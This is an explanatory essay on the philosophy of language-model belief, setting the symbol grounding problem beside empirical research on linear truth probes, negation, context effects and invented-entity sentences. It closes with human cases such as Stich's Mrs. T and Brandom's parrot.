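# Can a language model believe what it does not understand? Truth judgements and the grounding problem

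## What is the grounding problem for a model's beliefs?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Many of them can sort true sentences from false ones, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this ever amounts to belief. Much of the disagreement is about the grounding problem, which is the question of what, if anything, connects a machine's words and internal states to the things those words are about.

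Suppose a model always marks the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" as true but does not understand what a capital or a country is. It cannot explain either word or draw any conclusion from the sentence. Does this "stipulated model" believe that Paris is the capital of France?

The case for saying that the model believes Paris is the capital of France rests on its reliability. The sentence is true, the model never gets it wrong, and people ordinarily credit one another with beliefs on much weaker evidence. The objection is that a belief about Paris is a belief about a city, and nothing in the description connects the model to any city. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same sentence to argue that training teaches a model that people say "Paris is the capital of France", which is a different fact from Paris being the capital. *The Outputs of Large Language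 Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that if models have any implicit beliefs, those beliefs concern statistical correlations between pieces of text. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which roughly half of the specialists in language processing thought that training on nothing but text could give a model some non-trivial understanding of language.

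### From text to activations

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. GPT-4's software, for example, cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The model then replaces each token with a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, so the vector for "capital" differs after "France's" and after "the investor's". The list of numbers the model computes for a piece of text at a given layer is the text's activation at that layer.

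After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model gives "Paris" a high probability. It learns to do this during training, when an automatic procedure repeats the same step many times: it compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal settings) to make that token a little more probable in that context. The procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so if the training text had given Lyon as France's capital, the same corrections would have pushed the model towards "Lyon". Developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it towards answers that are helpful or accurate.

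A researcher can look for a truth judgement in two places. One is the output: ask the model whether the sentence is true and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false". The other is the activation, and reading it takes a probe, a small separate classifier. The commonest kind is linear. If the activation is a list of numbers h₁, h₂, …, h_d, the probe has one weight for each of them and an offset b, and it computes

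w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

A positive total counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". The researcher sets the weights using sentences whose truth value is known, then tests the probe on new sentences. If it classifies them accurately, the weights pick out a direction in the space of activations that separates true sentences from false ones. Researchers have reported such "truth directions" in several models.

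van Duijn and colleagues attach two cautions to the method. A powerful enough probe may learn the task for itself, in which case its success reflects the probe's training more than anything in the model. And information that a probe can extract may be information that the model never uses. A linear probe is too simple to learn much on its own, which is a good part of its appeal, but simplicity does nothing about the other worry. To meet that one, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

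### Three questions about one sentence

When people ask whether a model believes that Paris is the capital of France, they may be asking whether it tracks the truth of that sentence, whether its states are about Paris and France, or whether it understands what a capital is. Even a flawless probe would settle only one of these questions. They are easy to confuse when discussing language models, but they are distinct, and in familiar cases they have different answers.

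A verdict tracks the truth only if it depends, by some route, on how things are. Getting one sentence right isn't enough, since a rubber stamp that prints "true" on everything could do the same. But a verdict can depend on how things are without being about them. Imagine a woman who reads no Chinese but has learned, from months of reward and correction, which strings of Chinese characters to tick. She ticks the string that means "Paris is the capital of France". If the capital had been a different city, her teachers would have rewarded a different string, so her ticks track the truth even though her thoughts, as far as anyone can tell, are about shapes on paper.

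A map that puts Paris on the Mediterranean coast is wrong about Paris, and it can be wrong only because it represents Paris. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) treats this possibility of error as a mark of representation in general. One of its examples is a group of neurons in the visual cortex whose function is to detect edges. Certain optical illusions make these neurons fire where there is no edge, and they then misrepresent the scene. So the neurons have states that are about edges, though nobody supposes that they understand what an edge is.

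Even more often, people understand a claim but are wrong about whether it is true. A civics teacher who is convinced that Sydney is the capital of Australia knows what a capital is but has the wrong city.

The teacher in that last case does believe that Sydney is the capital, so a belief can be false. But it is hard to see how anyone could believe this without being in a state that is about Sydney. Belief therefore plausibly requires aboutness, which no accuracy score measures. Probes are best at detecting agreement with the truth, which an individual belief can lack. The hardest question is whether belief also requires understanding, and this is where the stipulated model raises a problem.

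### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

Three stories, from 1980, 1990 and 2020, frame the argument over machines and meaning. Each makes a different point, though people often cite them together as if they made the same one.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) is about understanding, and its immediate target was a set of programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he did not, even though this isn't stated in the story. Enthusiasts concluded that the program literally understood the story.

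Searle replied by imagining himself doing the program's job by hand. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules specify which symbols to hand back in response to which others, going by shape alone. Unknown to Searle, the people outside call one batch a "story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. A computer running the program would have nothing that Searle lacks, so it wouldn't understand the Chinese either. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

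An early objection, the systems reply, is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rule book and scratch paper. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and do all the work mentally. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still understand no Chinese. This answer is less decisive than it sounds, because Searle assumes that no part of a person can understand what the person does not, and parts sometimes have properties that the whole lacks. Still, anyone who thinks that some part of the person understands Chinese needs to explain what makes this true, beyond the fact that the answers are good.

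The stipulated model does much less than the room, since it returns one verdict on one sentence while the room answers any question about any story. If Searle is right that the room doesn't understand the stories, the model doesn't understand its sentence either. Even if he is wrong, that gives us no reason to think the model understands, because people are tempted to credit the room with understanding only because it can answer such a wide range of questions.

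Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, shifted the question from understanding to meaning. Suppose you must learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more characters, never to what any of them mean. Harnad thought the task would be difficult if Chinese were your second language, though codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and a lifetime's experience. He thought it would be impossible if Chinese were your first language, which is the position of a machine that has only symbols. The machine's symbols, like the words in a book, have meaning because people interpret them. Harnad called such meaning parasitic and contrasted it with intrinsic meaning, which a system's states would have even if nobody interpreted them.

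Harnad used "symbols" to mean arbitrary tokens that a program manipulates according to explicit rules, and his 1990 paper denies that neural networks are symbol systems. It even proposes networks as a natural way to ground symbols, since a network might learn which features of its sensory input distinguish a horse from a donkey. Language models are neural networks, so the problem as the paper states it doesn't apply to them. A similar problem still does, because the network Harnad had in mind received input from the senses, while a model trained on text receives only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate the problem in terms of vectors. They argue that a vector related only to other vectors seems no better off than a word defined only by other words. Harnad replied in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), that this was not really new, because calculating with vectors is itself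 a way of manipulating symbols.

The octopus story is the most recent of the three and the only one written with language models in mind. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of a couple of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

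According to Bender and Koller, the octopus lacks meaning, which they define as a relation M between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use expressions. M consists of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use e to convey. To understand e is to recover i. A learner who receives only text sees the expressions but never the intents. Bender and Koller argue that such a learner cannot work out M or an expression's conventional meaning, which is the part of its meaning that stays constant from one use to the next.

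Part of this argument is a prediction about behaviour, and that prediction has held up poorly. Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, a 2019 model, with the bear emergency, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that later models often respond quite sensibly to questions like the one about the catapult. They retell the story with an octopus whose deception the islanders may never discover. In this version the octopus makes no mistakes, so the argument rests, like Searle's, on an intuition about whether something that performs flawlessly understands.

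The argument also bears less directly on belief than on conversation, because a belief need not be meant to communicate anything. A castaway with no cable can believe that a bear is nearby, so a proof that models neither have communicative intents nor recover them would leave open whether they have beliefs. The claim about conventional meaning is a more serious challenge, because a system with no way to connect the word "capital" to capitals seems to lack what it would need to form a belief about them.

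### Five kinds of grounding

"Route" is vague, and so is "grounding", which researchers in different fields use for quite different connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. These have little in common, as the word "capital" illustrates.

Referential grounding is the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about. For "capital", it is whatever makes the word, or a model's activation for the word, refer to the status that Paris and Canberra have and Lyon and Sydney lack.

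Sensorimotor grounding ties a concept to the perceptions and movements that go with it. The concept of football has plenty of it, such as the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick, but the concept of a capital has very little. A person may picture a domed parliament on hearing the word "capital", but nobody can see that a city is a capital the way they can see that it is large. Human speakers would therefore also fail a test that required rich sensorimotor grounding for every word.

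Relational grounding connects a representation with other representations in the same system, as when it links "capital" with "city", "country" and "government". People acquire some of it by accepting sentences that their community treats as beyond question, such as "Bachelors are unmarried". Ordinary language models pick up many of these relations because text is full of them, but the stipulated model has none that it can use.

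Communicative grounding happens in conversation, when people work out what they each mean by a word. An investor and a geographer who both talk about capital have to notice that the investor means money and the geographer means a city. In a subtler case, two people may disagree over whether the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam or The Hague until they discover that one means the official capital and the other means the city where the government sits.

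Epistemic grounding, finally, links a word to stored information, such as a database with a row for each country and a column for its capital. A program that looks up France and returns Paris has this kind of grounding and may have no other kind. The stipulated model could be a table like this with a single row. It would then resemble, on a tiny scale, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. The machine, now called Blockhead, holds a conversation by retrieving prepared replies from an enormous memory. Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that Blockhead would not be intelligent, however good its replies.

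Of the five kinds of grounding, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider only referential grounding essential to Harnad's problem, and they argue for this by ruling out the other four. If "capital" is linked to a mental image, something must still connect the image to the world. The same is true if it is linked to the word "city", a database entry or another speaker's concept, because each of these is another representation that needs its own connection. They allow an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license, but "capital" is not a logical word. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adopts the same five-way division and emphasizes how referential and relational grounding bear on each other.

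Harnad agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the problem concerns reference, but disagrees about how words come to refer. In *Vector Grounding?*, he treats a word as directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the things it refers to. He estimates that a person needs at least around 1,000 such words, and could then learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions alone. Someone who already recognises enough of the things mentioned in the definition of "capital" could easily learn the word this way. On this view, a model trained only on text has no directly grounded words, so it can't ground other words through definitions, though a robot that learned to recognise and manipulate objects might be able to. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models can achieve reference without recognising or handling things, through text and the right sort of training.

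In a 2026 summary of their position, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language. A complete solution to the grounding problem as they conceive it would settle whether a model's states are about Paris, but not whether the model understands what a capital is.

### The stipulated model and the systems of 2026

Nobody has built the stipulated model, and there would be little point in building it. The systems people use in 2026 take images as well as text, search the web, run code and can explain at length what a capital is. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* notes that they can tell Paris, France from Paris, Texas.

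These abilities challenge the octopus story in particular, because the octopus had only the cable. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a system that deletes a file and then fails to open it, which gives it feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". They add that this feedback reaches the model mostly as further text, and that it changes the model's parameters only if developers use records of such episodes for more training. Images don't guarantee grounding either. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model that receives photographs of Paris might represent only patterns of pixels unless its training connected those patterns to the city. A good explanation of a word is also weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person, since the same textbook describes models that define an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then fail to apply it.

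The imaginary case is useful because real systems have too many abilities at once. A current chatbot judges the sentence about Paris correctly, but it can also do many other things with the word "capital". If it seems natural to say that the chatbot believes the sentence, the reason may be its correct verdict or these other abilities. We have to remove the other abilities to find out how far the verdict alone supports attributing a belief. Researchers are often in a similar position. Someone who trains a successful truth probe on a model's activations has learned that the activations separate true sentences from false ones, but not yet what else the model can do with those sentences.

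## What do probes for truth find inside a model?

Researchers usually train a truth probe on the activation for a sentence's last word or its full stop. The position matters because the model computes each word's activation from only that word and the words before it. In "Paris is the capital of France", "France" is the first word whose activation can contain a judgement of the whole sentence.

The probe receives only these activations, not the sentences. A linear probe converts its weighted sum, z, into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a large positive sum gives a number near 1 and a large negative sum gives a number near 0. Training adjusts the probe's weights to bring this number closer to the correct label, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. The language model's parameters do not change.

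If half of the test sentences are true, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. A harder test uses a new subject as well as new sentences, for example by training the probe on cities and chemical elements and testing it on animals. A probe that had learned only which cities go with which countries should do no better than guessing on the animal sentences.

### Early probes, with and without labels

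Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used this harder test in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They assembled 6,084 statements on six subjects, from "Tripoli is a city in Libya" to "Alan Turing invented the power loom", then trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth. Their probes were small neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns than linear probes. The results were good enough that the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the experiment on a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b. Their probes correctly classified about 72% of the statements about animals, 81% to 83% of those about scientific facts and 97% of an extra set about capital cities. The last figure overstates how well the probes handle new subjects, because many of the statements about capitals overlapped with statements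 about cities in the training set.

A probe trained in this way needs people to supply the answers, so researchers can train it only on questions that people have already settled. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without the answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs made up of a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻. Nobody tells the probe which of the two is true. It gives each a score p between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

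(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises inconsistency. If a sentence has a 95% chance of being true, its negation should have a 5% chance, so the two scores should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by scoring everything 0.5, so the second term penalises scores close to 0.5.

Suppose a probe scores "Paris is the capital of France" 0.95 and "Paris is not the capital of France" 0.90. The first term of the loss is (0.95 − 0.10)², or 0.7225. The second term is the square of the lower score, 0.90², or 0.81. The loss is 1.5325, out of a maximum of 2. Scoring both sentences 0.5 would reduce it to 0.25, and scores of 0.95 and 0.05 would reduce it to 0.0025.

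But scores of 0.05 and 0.95 would also give 0.0025. The loss is just as low for a probe that has every answer backwards, so researchers have to decide afterwards which end of the scale means "true". No probe of this kind can have an accuracy below 50%, because they can always reverse its answers. The scores also don't measure the model's confidence, since moving them from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 always lowers the loss, however uncertain the model is.

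The probes Burns and colleagues built were often more than 80% accurate, and tended to be slightly more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked directly. So a model's activations sometimes separated true from false where its output did not. The method was much less accurate (62.1%) on GPT-J, the only model in their study with the same basic architecture as ChatGPT.

### The trouble with "not"

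Azaria and Mitchell's sentences contained hardly any negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote negated versions of some of the scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes on those. Accuracy fell from above 80% to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

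A probe unaffected by the word "not" would classify each negated fact the same way as the original. If it classified roughly 82% of the originals correctly, it would therefore get roughly 18% of the negations right. The actual probes did better than that, because adding "not" changed their scores, but it didn't reliably reverse them as it reverses the truth of a sentence.

Burns and colleagues' method should have done better, because negation is built into its loss. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations, the probes reached a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the average score was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. The probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Such a probe has nearly perfect consistency and confidence, but it would mark "Rome is the capital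 of France" as true. Burns and colleagues had foreseen this problem and rescaled the activations to hide which sentences contained negations, but the rescaling didn't work on these sentences.

Later researchers took negation into account from the start. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark located truth directions by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The result is an arrow from the centre of the false cluster to the centre of the true one. The arrow for plain statements about cities pointed in a noticeably different direction from the arrow for negated ones.

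Lennart Bürger and colleagues argued in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that probes can fail on negated sentences because truth occupies two dimensions of the activation space. True and false sentences separate in the same way along the first dimension whether or not they contain a negation, but the separation along the second reverses when a negation is present. In simplified form, let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let a and b be the weights a probe gives to the two dimensions. The probe's score is (a + b)t for a plain sentence and (a − b)t for a negated one. Training on plain sentences fixes only the sum a + b. If b is larger than a, the probe is right about plain sentences and wrong about negated ones, which is close to the pattern Levinstein and Herrmann observed.

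With such refinements, probes are highly accurate on simple sentences. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 classifier that was 94% accurate on clear truths and lies, using activations from layer 12 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In that experiment, a linear probe could separate true from false by the early to middle layers, but the separation was harder to find in later layers. So a model's earlier layers may have sorted a statement correctly even when its answer is wrong.

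Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model used what their probes detected. They asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". Then they moved the activation along the truth direction, from the true side to the false side, and let the model finish its computation. Probability shifted from "True" to "False", as it should if the model relies on that direction.

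### Four standards for a belief-like state

Because probes can mislead in many ways, it would help to know what a successful one must find. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four standards that an internal state should meet before we treat it as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy, meaning that the state should usually match the truth on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain why it performs so well, and that false beliefs would explain little of its success. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test. Azaria and Mitchell's probes showed that accuracy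 alone isn't enough, because other properties can coincide with truth on any set of sentences that people can label.

Coherence concerns how verdicts on different sentences fit together. If the state marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation of either as false. Researchers should also be able to read off a verdict on a compound sentence, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", in the same way as for either half. Without some coherence, it is hard to say what the model's view is. Researchers can test for coherence even when they don't know the answer. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a coherent state will not mark both "even" and "odd" as true. However, many properties other than truth are also coherent, and one such as "most people in the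 West believe this" could pass many of the tests.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model's internal state should work on every subject, so a probe trained on cities should also work on arithmetic or medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this standard because people want to know what a model believes in areas where they can't check the answer, and a method that needed new labels for every subject would be useless there. They accept that a model could track truth in a more piecemeal way, and that it might then have beliefs of some sort without a single representation of truth. A uniform direction also might not represent truth, since sentence length could have the same direction in every subject too.

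The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the state when deciding what to write. Levinstein and Herrmann earlier imagined someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of a very unreliable uncle. The predictions depend on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. Similarly, a probe's predictions might depend on a model's internal state without being beliefs the model uses when deciding what to write.

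It is hard to test whether a model uses a representation of truth. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, they know that the model should continue with "is" rather than "are". They can't make a similar prediction for beliefs, because honest and deceptive speakers both benefit from knowing the truth but use it differently. Marks and Tegmark's test has another problem, which is that a direction that only controlled whether the model wrote the word "True" could pass it. Herrmann and Levinstein sketch a better test. Researchers would tell a model that it is raining and ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, then shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommended the newspaper, the shift would have influenced a decision that didn't involve labelling anything true or false.

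None of the four standards requires the model's words to refer to anything. In a footnote, Herrmann and Levinstein set aside symbol grounding, reference and communicative intent because they are interested in how beliefs track truth and guide action. That is a reasonable limit for a paper, but a state could meet all four standards and leave the grounding question open. With enough training, the woman who learned which strings of Chinese characters to tick might tick true sentences on every subject, reverse her verdict whenever the character for "not" appeared, and use her verdicts to choose which strings to hand on. She would then meet the standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, though her thoughts might still be about shapes on paper.

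The stipulated model, however, would fail these standards. It is accurate about the one sentence it judges, but it lacks coherence and uniformity because it has no verdict on "Paris is not the capital of France" or on anything to do with arithmetic. The standards therefore rule out an isolated correct verdict, but not a much larger model of the same kind that gives coherent verdicts on millions of sentences with no more grasp of what they are about.

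### Do real models meet the standards?

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards to real models. They trained linear probes on the residual stream (the list of numbers that each layer receives, adds to and passes on) and on the outputs of single attention heads (the separate units that carry out self-attention within a layer).

Mendozza and Søgaard found strong accuracy in large models. They also found evidence of use, since pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did afterwards. Coherence was only moderate when they measured it with calibrated probes and by testing probes trained on one dataset on another. The probes met the uniformity standard when the training data were diverse. Results were most encouraging for the attention heads, and they conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard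 philosophical accounts.

The moderate result on coherence deserves the most attention, because earlier probes failed there. The result on uniformity is also conditional, since a probe trained on many subjects may do well on all of them either because the model has one representation of truth or because training produced a workable compromise between several. Testing the probe on subjects unlike any in its training data would help to separate these explanations.

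Related work on models' own answers suggests that such tests can be demanding. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports on probes that predict whether a model has answered a question correctly. Each score is the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A probe on the model's hidden states scored 0.87 on data like its training data and 0.62 on other kinds of data. A probe based on attention heads scored 0.87 and 0.74. This fits with Mendozza and Søgaard's better results for heads, though judging a model's own answer is a different task from judging a sentence that someone else has supplied.

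### When the surrounding text changes

Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a belief should be during a conversation. People don't usually stop believing that Paris is the capital of France because they have read an unrelated paragraph. But a model's activations for a sentence depend on all the text before it, so a truth direction found in isolated sentences may be wrong for the same sentences in a longer text.

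Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far the direction moves when a model is given a relevant passage of text. They asked four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or reject statements, with and without the passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false response from the activation before a true one. They then calculated the angle between the direction this gave without the passage and the direction it gave with it. An angle of 0° would mean that the passage had left the direction unchanged, and 90° would mean that the two directions had nothing in common.

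In the early layers the angle was close to 90°. It dropped sharply in the middle layers, reaching its lowest point around layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller ones, but it never reached zero. In later layers it stayed level for most kinds of text. When the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, as one naming Lyon as the capital of France would, the angle was larger throughout, and in three of the four models it grew again towards the end. Context also tended to lengthen the arrows, pushing the activations for true and false responses further apart.

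These arrows may not be truth directions in quite the sense Marks and Tegmark meant. The true response to a true statement is to support it, and the true response to a false statement is to reject it. Swapping the true and false labels for a statement would therefore reverse both of its arrows but leave the angle between them unchanged. So the angle measures how context changes the difference between supporting a statement and rejecting it, whether the statement is true or false. This is still relevant to belief, since believers accept and reject claims, and Adarsh and colleagues confirmed that moving activations along the arrows reliably flipped the models' responses. But the angle doesn't show that a single representation of truth rotates when the context changes.

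### Sentences about places that don't exist

"The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is neither true nor false, because the places don't exist. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) used thousands of sentences like this one to find out what happens when a model has no information about the things a sentence names. Some were about invented medicines and diseases, such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia", and others defined invented words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mixed these sentences with true and false ones about real cities, medicines and words, and ran them all through 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

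An ordinary truth probe has no good way to handle Staakess because it places every sentence on a line from false to true, so less support for a sentence automatically means more support for its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a model may have too little support for either a sentence or its negation. They count a sentence as true for a model if the model's stored information supports it above some threshold, false if the information supports its negation above a threshold, and neither if both fall short.

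For a fair comparison, the study added a procedure that let the older probes abstain. It turns a probe's score into a set of labels chosen to contain the right one with a given probability, and a sentence counted as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one label. Even so, the older probes often confidently marked sentences about invented things as true or false. Some also gave confident verdicts partway through a sentence, on words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence had claimed anything. When asked directly instead, the models tended to overuse one of the three answers. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, for example, called far too many sentences false.

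Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then built a probe that combines three linear classifiers, one each for true, false and neither, and uses every word of the sentence. It was more accurate than the older probes and worked better on subjects outside its training data. The directions it learned for true and false weren't opposites, since their cosine similarity was well above −1. Pushing activations along the new probe's "true" direction raised the probability of correct completions relative to random ones, with an effect of 0.439 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.155 for the direction found by subtracting averages. A probe based on Bürger and colleagues' two dimensions came close, at 0.411, even though it was worse at classifying sentences from new subjects. A direction can evidently influence what a model writes, and so meet the standard of use, without being reliable enough across subjects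 to meet the standard of uniformity.

The third signal might be a judgement that a sentence lacks support, or just a response to an unfamiliar name. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave their invented names letter patterns like those of real ones, which makes it less likely that the signal reflects odd spelling, but a name can look ordinary and still be new to the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true.

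In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) separated familiarity from truth by adding fiction. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" isn't true of the real world, but Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, probably appears many times in a model's training data. The city of Norminsk, which the researchers' collaborators invented, almost certainly never appears there. The researchers examined, across 21 models, how much treating each kind of sentence as true would change verdicts on sentences that really are true.

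In one experiment, researchers put 100 fictional or invented sentences before a true one and asked a model whether the true one was correct. They counted a retraction when the model called a sentence it had previously accepted false or neither. With invented places, the typical model retracted just over half of the true sentences about cities that it had previously accepted. It retracted 27% with fictional places and 17% with places described as they are in the fiction. Retractions were common for rare words, technical terms and ambiguous names such as Lima, which is a city in Ohio as well as the capital of Peru.

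In the other experiment, they retrained a probe with the fictional or invented sentences labelled as true. This made far less difference, and the probe retracted under 2% of the true sentences about cities and under 8% of the definitions. But only the first experiment changed what the model read. In the second, the model processed the same true sentences as before and produced the same activations, and only the probe's training labels were different. The results therefore don't show that the models held on to their beliefs internally while their answers wavered. To compare the two directly, a researcher would have to read the activations while the hundred invented sentences were still in the model's context.

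Experiments with invented names come close to testing truth judgement without understanding, but they remove only information about particular things. A model with no information about Staakess or Marbate may still understand what a city is. Invented definitions go further, since "Dostab is a scencer" contains almost nothing to understand, but there is also no correct judgement to make about it. Neither kind of sentence tests what the stipulated model does, which is to judge a familiar, true sentence correctly without grasping its concepts.

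## Can a person believe a sentence without understanding it?

The closest human counterpart to the stipulated model is probably Mrs. T. Stich (1983) describes her in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a somewhat idealised account of a real woman who worked for his family when he was a child. As a young woman, Mrs. T had followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still often told the story and explained how the assassination had affected the politics of the day. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. At first she forgot recent things, such as where she had left her knitting, and later she forgot how the Senate differs from the House of Representatives, what a president does and who George Washington was.

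Some weeks before Mrs. T died, Stich asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she said that he was assassinated. When he asked whether McKinley was alive or dead, she asked who he meant and then said she didn't remember. She didn't know what an assassination was, or whether an assassinated person dies. She had forgotten what dying was and couldn't say whether she had died herself, but she still said that McKinley was assassinated.

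Nearly everyone Stich asked said that Mrs. T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. He agrees that nobody can believe this without some idea of what an assassination is and some grasp of the difference between life and death. His poll was informal, and he warns that people's intuitions about what someone believes can change with the wording of the question, but he found the answers about Mrs. T overwhelmingly clear.

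Stich uses the case against the theory that a belief is a sentence stored in the brain, identified by what it would cause in combination with other stored sentences. "All men are mortal", for example, would combine with "Socrates was a man" to produce "Socrates was mortal". It has this power even in someone who has never heard of Socrates. Stich imagines the stored sentences as text on a small screen inside the head. Mrs. T's illness erases the screen bit by bit until "McKinley was assassinated" is almost the only sentence left. That sentence keeps all its powers, because it would combine with the others just as before if somebody restored them. The theory therefore implies that she still has the same belief. If she has in fact lost it, the reason must be that the other sentences are gone. Stich concludes that how we describe a belief depends on the person's whole network of related beliefs,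 a form of holism about belief.

Stich also imagines a case that doesn't involve illness. Paul, a man of our own time, accidentally acquires one stored sentence from the science of the distant future: "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers." He may even say it aloud occasionally, but he still doesn't share the future scientists' belief, and Stich doubts that his isolated sentence counts as a belief at all.

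A milder case is Stich's eight-year-old son, who asserts that E = mc². Stich is strongly inclined to think that the belief behind the boy's words is radically different from a physicist's. To acquire the physicist's belief, the boy would need to learn a great deal of physics and embed the equation in it. Stich doesn't deny that his son believes something, but he refuses to say what the content of that belief is, because he thinks ordinary psychology has no such thing as "the content" of a belief. It has only the sentences we use to describe one another's beliefs, which can fit well or badly.

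### The parrot that says "red"

Mrs. T has lost almost all the beliefs that were once connected to her sentence, while Robert Brandom's parrot never had any. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, a chapter of Brandom's book *Articulating Reasons* (2000), a trainer has taught the parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, which it does with perfect reliability. A person standing beside it might say the same words on all the same occasions. Brandom asks what the person has that the parrot lacks.

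Brandom, drawing on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, argues that to grasp a concept is to know, in practice, what follows from applying it and what it follows from. A person treats "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" and as ruling out "That's green". A parrot that reliably says "That's red" when it sees something red does none of this, so its words mean nothing to it, though they may be informative to us. Reliability isn't enough for understanding, since a thermostat reliably turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees, and even a piece of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others. Brandom also concludes that nobody can have just one concept, because grasping a concept consists partly in connecting it with others.

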